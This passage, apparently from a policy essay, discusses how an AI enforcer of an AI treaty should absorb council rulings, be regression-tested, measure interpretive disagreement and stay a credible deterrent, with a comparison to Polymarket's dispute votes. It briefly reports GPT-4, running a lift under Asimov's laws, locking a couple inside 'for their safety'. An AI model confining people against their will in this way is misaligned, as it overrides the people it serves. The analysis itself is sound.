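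If an honest developer loses its case, repayment alone leaves it roughly where it would have been if it had obeyed. The multiplier of 1.67 would leave it worse off, so the treaty should apply the multiplier only when the developer concealed facts or repeated conduct that the panel had already ruled unlawful. Honest parties also find it easier to stop if they can recover some of their costs. In the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, American officials considered letting the Soviet Union salvage part of its investment for other uses. The treaty also shouldn't require a confession. A foreign ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", because the Americans wanted an admission that the Soviet Union was determined not to give.

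The enforcer might clear each of the four stages separately because a single job at 40 per cent of the cap looks harmless. A treaty could require the enforcer to add up related jobs over a year and refer the whole group when their combined effect matches something the treaty forbids. This is probably the best defence against splitting conduct into pieces that look lawful. It would burden honest developers that train in stages for technical reasons, though advance clearance could reduce this.

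The American statement of 1988 shows how an accuser could misuse such a rule. In it, the United States combined its complaint about Krasnoyarsk with weaker ones and argued that Soviet activities, taken together, suggested preparation for a nationwide missile defence. One of the weaker complaints concerned parts of two dismantled radars that the Soviet Union had moved to Gomel. The United States called this illegal "deployment", a word the treaty did not define, and publicly charged a violation before its inspectors had seen the parts. The inspectors found disassembled equipment. The Soviet Union later destroyed it, although Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, thought moving it was no more a violation than taking an American radar back to the factory.

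Only acts that inspectors have confirmed should therefore count toward a pattern, however many unproven accusations there are. The enforcer should also send the panel the innocent explanation for each act and say whether a single cause, such as a shortage of chips, could explain all the acts.

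## Applying rulings to later cases and keeping enforcement credible

Once the council has ruled on the four training runs, the enforcer has to apply the ruling to the next developer that splits its training. Otherwise the council has to answer the same question in every new case, and developers continue to benefit from an ambiguity that the ruling should have removed.

### Three ways to return a ruling

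The simplest method is to keep rulings in a file that the enforcer must search before it decides a case. A new ruling can take effect within hours. The enforcer can cite any ruling it relies on, so the losing state can check whether the ruling fits the case. The main weakness is that the search can miss a relevant ruling, for example when the ruling refers to a "run" but the developer's papers mention only "continued pre-training sessions".

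The parties could instead write the ruling into the treaty's definition of "run", which the enforcer reads in every case under the cap. The enforcer would then not have to search for the ruling, but the new wording would also apply to cases the council wasn't asked about. Suppose a company updates its model every night with the day's news, starting each time from the previous night's weights. Under the council's twelve-month test, its 365 small jobs count as a single run, which might exceed the cap. An enforcer that treated the ruling as a precedent could notice that the council was thinking of four large stages and refer the case, but a definition leaves it little room to do so.

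The third method is retraining. Engineers adjust the enforcer's weights until its answers match the rulings. The model may then learn a way of reasoning that no single ruling states. But afterwards nobody can show which ruling produced a given answer, and training on rulings about "run" may change how the model reads unrelated clauses. If the council overrules itself, the engineers can't simply delete the old ruling from the weights.

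| Method | Speed | Traceability | Risk of changing answers nobody referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of rulings | Hours | Good: the enforcer cites the ruling | Low, unless it applies the ruling too widely |
| Amended rule | Weeks or months | Good: the enforcer cites the new text | Moderate: the text governs every case under the clause |
| Retraining | Weeks, with tests | Poor | High: unrelated clauses may be affected |

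*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with retraining. It examines Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and ranks answers according to written principles, and engineers train the final model on those judgments. If the judging model reads a principle broadly in one case and narrowly in the next, the inconsistency carries over to the final model.

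An AI treaty should therefore require every ruling to go in the file first. The parties can add well-tested rulings to the text every year or two, and engineers can retrain the enforcer to improve how it reads treaties in general.

### Running the settled cases again

After any update, the operators should run a library of settled cases through the enforcer again. Software engineers rerun tests after changing a program for the same reason, to check whether the change broke something that used to work.

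Suppose the library holds 2,000 cases. Before the operators add the ruling on linked jobs, they list the 12 cases whose answers it should change. They then compare the old and new versions on all 2,000. If 30 answers change, people have to examine the 18 that nobody expected. Some may correct old mistakes. But at that rate, the answers to about 90 of a year's 10,000 questions would change without anyone deciding that they should.

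Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different days, so the operators should run the old version twice. If its answers differ on ten cases, the update may not have caused all 18 unexpected results. The operators should also count changes in confidence. If the enforcer's confidence in a breach rises from 96 to 99 per cent, its answer stays the same, but under the thresholds used earlier it now imposes a sanction instead of referring the case.

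Even if none of 2,000 cases changes unexpectedly, the true rate of such changes could be as high as 0.15 per cent, or 15 questions a year. A library of settled cases also can't reveal changes in the answers to unsettled questions. To find those, the operators can run both versions on several thousand invented cases and have people review only the ones where the versions disagree. Nobody needs to know the right answers beforehand.

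The check may also reveal old decisions that the new ruling contradicts. For example, the enforcer might have cleared five linked jobs the year before. The enforcer shouldn't penalize a developer that relied on that clearance, though the developer should follow the ruling from then on. If the ruling shows that a sanction was wrong, the enforcer should lift it.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

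An ambiguous rule will keep producing referrals, so a council might want to know which rules cause the most disagreement and whether better wording would help. Using rules for chatbots, He and colleagues tested both. In their opening example, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the lift for their safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out under the same rules, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm.

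To measure disagreement, they ask several "reasonable interpreters" whether some conduct complies with a rule and calculate the entropy of the answers:

disagreement = −(sum over the possible answers of share × log₂ share)

With two possible answers, the score is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five interpreters, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

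A study by He and colleagues turned 56 of the principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude into rules. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, then applied the rules to real conversations between people and chatbots. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85 per cent.

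They then gave the models 12 instructions on how to interpret the rules, based on the methods of American courts. These included a narrow instruction to keep to a rule's words and a broad one to follow its purpose. They tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations, and the models disagreed the most or nearly the most when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on others. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. A treaty that doesn't specify an interpretive method might therefore get an enforcer that reads its prohibitions broadly, although many governments would expect a narrow reading.

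Limiting interpreters to fewer methods can increase disagreement, although He et al. argue that it can't. If ten of twelve interpreters find a breach and two don't, the disagreement score is 0.65. If a treaty permits only four of the methods, and the four interpreters who use them split evenly, the score rises to 1. A council should test such an instruction on its own clauses before imposing it.

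In a second experiment, He and colleagues rewrote the rules. This time one model, Qwen2.5-32B, acted as all 12 interpreters by following each instruction in turn. A smaller model saw three conversations that had split the interpreters and proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording that produced the least disagreement on a set of contested conversations. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early once the gains were tiny. In another version, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text. Disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell sharply for all five rules they tested.

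| What the rule required of a response | Best rewrite | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, family, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
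| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in these rewrites. Yet the first three rewrites turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. Under the old wording of the first rule, interpreters could disagree about whether a cake recipe complied, because it doesn't oppose torture. Under the new wording it plainly complies, because it doesn't promote torture. Some of the new agreement probably comes from requiring less of the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that requiring opposition differs from forbidding endorsement, and that their method doesn't guarantee a rewrite matches what the rule's author intended.

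A treaty clause could lose force in the same way. A program told to reduce disagreement about "severely interfere" might propose "disable by force", which is clear but permits much that the parties wanted to prohibit. The method is more useful for finding clauses that need attention and suggesting drafts. The parties should decide whether to adopt a draft after lawyers have listed the conduct it would newly permit or forbid. The interpreters were also all one fairly small model given different instructions, so human lawyers might still disagree about the new wording.

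### Rulings on cases that have not happened

The council could also rule on hypothetical cases before a dispute arises, a practice that *Treaty-Following AI* calls jurisprudential red teaming. It could, for example, decide the four-run case with gaps of one month, six months and two years between stages, and then with a different developer running the last stage. Comparing these rulings would show which facts matter to the council, which a single real case can't show.

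These rulings would also help test the enforcer's calibration. If the enforcer gives a 70 per cent chance of breach in each of 60 invented cases, the council should find a breach in about 42. Chance alone could easily move that number by seven either way, so the test would expose only serious overconfidence, but it would do so before the enforcer had sanctioned anybody.

Courts often refuse such questions. In 1793, while France and Britain were at war, President George Washington's government sent the US Supreme Court justices 29 questions, many of them about American treaties with France. The justices declined to answer, citing the separation of powers. In 1980 the EU's Court of Justice declined to rule in *Foglia v Novello*, in which an Italian wine merchant and his customer both believed a French tax was unlawful and had arranged their contract to get a ruling on it.

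Judges also have practical reasons for this caution, besides the lack of anyone with a real stake in the argument. An early answer commits a court before anyone knows its consequences. If the rule turns out to be bad, the judges must either apply it anyway or lose some authority by abandoning it. A court that answers general questions when it has no dispute to decide also starts to look like a legislature.

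Some courts, however, do give advisory opinions. Canada's Supreme Court answers questions from the federal government, and in 1998 it advised on whether Quebec could lawfully secede unilaterally. The International Court of Justice gives advisory opinions to UN bodies. An AI treaty could give its council the same power, which would remove the constitutional objection but not the practical ones. To limit the damage if a hypothetical ruling is mistaken, the enforcer could follow it only until the first real case, in which either side could reargue the point.

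It is also hard to decide when the council should interpret terms that were left vague on purpose. A state might refuse to join if it learns the council's reading before ratification, but may feel that the others have trapped it if it learns only afterwards. The council should probably begin with technical terms such as "run", on which governments have less at stake, and interpret the deliberately vague ones only when a real dispute arises.

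### Whether referral weakens the threat

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position in a conflict by giving up their freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. Leskelä uses the game of chicken as an example, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

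An AI enforcer could deter breaches by applying penalties automatically, which gives officials no chance to decide that punishing a powerful state isn't worth the trouble. The objection is that referring cases to humans restores that chance, and the state that the enforcer is supposed to deter can see this.

Suppose a breach gains a state 40 units and the penalty is 50. The enforcer penalises 95 per cent of the breaches it decides itself, while the council penalises 40 per cent of those it receives. If r is the share of breaches that the enforcer refers, and a state can't predict whether it will refer a particular one, then

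expected penalty = 50 × [0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.40 × r] = 47.5 − 27.5 × r

A breach brings no net gain if the expected penalty is at least 40, which requires r to be at most 7.5 ÷ 27.5, or about 27 per cent.

| Share of breaches referred | Expected penalty | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5 | No |
| 10% | 44.8 | No |
| 27% | 40.1 | No, narrowly |
| 50% | 33.8 | Yes |
| 80% | 25.5 | Yes |
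| 100% | 20.0 | Yes |

This is a share of breaches, and it can be far larger than the share of all questions that the enforcer refers. In the earlier example, the enforcer refers only 300 of its 10,000 questions, or 3 per cent. But most of the 10,000 are routine declarations by developers that obeyed the treaty, while about 160 of the 300 doubtful cases are breaches. If there are 200 breaches in total, the enforcer refers 80 per cent of them, and developers benefit from breaking the treaty. An enforcer could therefore report that it decides 97 per cent of questions itself and still fail to deter breaches. The parties should track how many confirmed breaches went through the council, although the count will miss undetected breaches.

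The condition also averages over all breaches. A state that knows its breach will look doubtful faces an expected penalty of 20, no matter how few breaches the enforcer refers overall. States exploit this when they contrive disputes.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because the 95 per cent penalty rate applies to clear breaches. The enforcer refers doubtful cases, and if it decided those itself, it would penalise a smaller share of the breaches among them. Under the costs used earlier, an enforcer without a council would sanction only when it put the probability of a breach above 80 per cent. If the 300 doubtful cases are spread evenly across the band, it would sanction 60 of them, including about 53 of the 160 real breaches, and clear the other 107 breaches. It would therefore penalise about 33 per cent of the breaches, compared with 40 per cent under the council, so removing the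 council would slightly weaken deterrence in this example.

To penalise every doubtful breach, the machine would have to sanction all 300 cases, about 140 of which involve lawful conduct. The main reply to the objection is that enforcement depends on the parties' consent. States can leave a treaty or disconnect the meters, and a government that has been penalised several times for lawful conduct has good reason to do both. Schelling's driver benefits from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver notices and swerves. Otherwise they crash. Likewise, an enforcer that can't reconsider does the most damage when it has misread the treaty.

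States can also withdraw their consent if the council is too lenient. A state that sees the council repeatedly let its rival go unpunished will ask what it gains by obeying. The reply therefore supports referring doubtful cases, but it doesn't justify a council that clears nearly everyone.

Governments can raise the 27 per cent limit in several ways. If the council penalised 60 per cent of referred breaches, the limit would be 43 per cent. A penalty of 60 would raise it to 52 per cent, but would also make each wrongful sanction more harmful. Letting the board choose no penalty lowers the limit, which is another reason for a modest response that takes effect automatically.

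Over time, rulings do the most to keep enforcement credible, because each one can turn a doubtful kind of breach into a clear one. With 200 breaches a year, no more than 54 can go to the council if the treaty is to deter. Rulings would therefore have to make about two-thirds of the 160 referred breaches clear enough for the AI enforcer to handle, and it would have to penalise them as reliably as other clear breaches. Referrals will not fall if the council decides cases without stating a rule or if its rulings conflict.

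The parties can also keep most of Schelling's advantage by binding themselves to the procedure. The enforcer refers a doubtful case without asking any government, the panel has a deadline to decide what "run" means, and the enforcer applies the answer as soon as it arrives, so nobody can quietly drop the case.

### Polymarket's disputed bets

Some prediction markets already combine automatic payment with a human vote on doubtful cases. On Polymarket, people bet on whether an event will happen, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) pays $1 for each winning token. For bets on cryptocurrency prices, the program compares two readings from a data feed, and the same readings always give the same result. Most other outcomes go through UMA, an outside service.

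According to Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and deposits a bond, typically $750, and anyone who disagrees has two hours to deposit the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal stands. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second dispute sends the question to the holders of UMA's digital tokens. They debate for one or two days and then vote for about two more, so a disputed bet takes four to six days to settle. Polymarket may publish a clarification of a bet's rules, but it may not change the question's basic intent.

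According to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal analysis, a Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2 per cent of contracts lead to a vote. As with breaches, that share understates what is at stake. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026) describes another, over a bet of more than $60 million on whether a company would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Everyone agreed on these facts but disputed whether the sale or its confirmation had to come by the deadline.

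The best-known case is from 2025, when traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* notes that the rules based the outcome on "a consensus of credible reporting", and about a dozen news outlets had called the outfit a suit. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* lists the BBC and Reuters among the outlets cited against the token holders. But according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the token holders had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

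They voted three times, and "yes" never received more than about 7 per cent, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The bet settled as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading. One side could argue from the text, which pointed to the newspapers, and the other from consistency with the May decision. That decision was a vote for one of several listed outcomes, so it gave later voters an answer but no definition of a suit. A treaty council that returned only "breach" or "no breach" would create the same problem.

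### Voters with money on the outcome

Many traders blamed the voters' financial interests. The Defiant reported that three addresses supplied over 70 per cent of the vote in the suit dispute. A broader analysis by The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 per cent of UMA's active voters over the past year to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The ten largest wallets held over half of the votes in most disputes. The rules don't prevent people from voting on their own bets.

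These figures show opportunity and motive, but not how many results would have been different without voters who had a stake. A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the newspaper it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost. Polymarket's spokeswoman said the system spreads authority instead of giving it to one decision maker. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, conceded that the process was "messy". One voter, who admitted betting on disputes he helped to decide, argued that people without a stake spend five minutes at most on research. He may be right about their effort, but his stake rewards him for finding arguments for his own side.

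Large majorities are also weak evidence of a right answer here, because UMA fines voters in the minority. The idea comes from another part of Schelling's 1960 book, which explains how people who can't communicate often settle on the most obvious choice. If the true answer is the obvious one, a voter who wants to avoid the fine will choose it. But UMA's voters debate in public chatrooms before they vote, and some traders treat one group, which holds about 8 per cent of the votes, as a guide to the result. A voter who expects the large holders to vote "no" has a reason to vote "no" too. A treaty panel should not penalise dissent, because a dissenting opinion is evidence that a clause is unclear.

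The operators have since tightened control. Crypto Valley Journal reports that in March 2025 a single actor used a quarter of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way. The contract was a bet on a minerals deal, and Polymarket promised better systems afterwards, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) describes an August 2025 change that let only approved users propose outcomes, although Polymarket still stated in its own guide in late November 2026 that anyone could.

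In July 2026 the security company OpenZeppelin reviewed new code that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket. Its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes a trusted operator who must settle each request before the market can record a result, and a permanent record of every clarification. Such a record would suit a treaty's file of rulings because it shows which text was in force on which day. But the code sets no limit on how long a question can stay open. In November 2026 the token vote was still the last step for bets disputed twice. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

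Trading on Polymarket grew rapidly during these disputes, so the rulings did not drive users away overall. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, but new traders can replace those who leave, while no other country could replace the United States or China.

The comparison with Polymarket fails in other ways too. A bet moves money from one trader to another, whereas a wrongful sanction can start a conflict that harms both sides. Most traders can't affect the event they bet on, while states choose their conduct with the enforcer in mind, so we can't tell from Polymarket's record whether referral weakens deterrence. Polymarket's contracts also hold the money before a dispute begins, so a losing trader can't refuse to pay. An AI enforcer would have the same security only if each state gave it control of a large deposit when joining.
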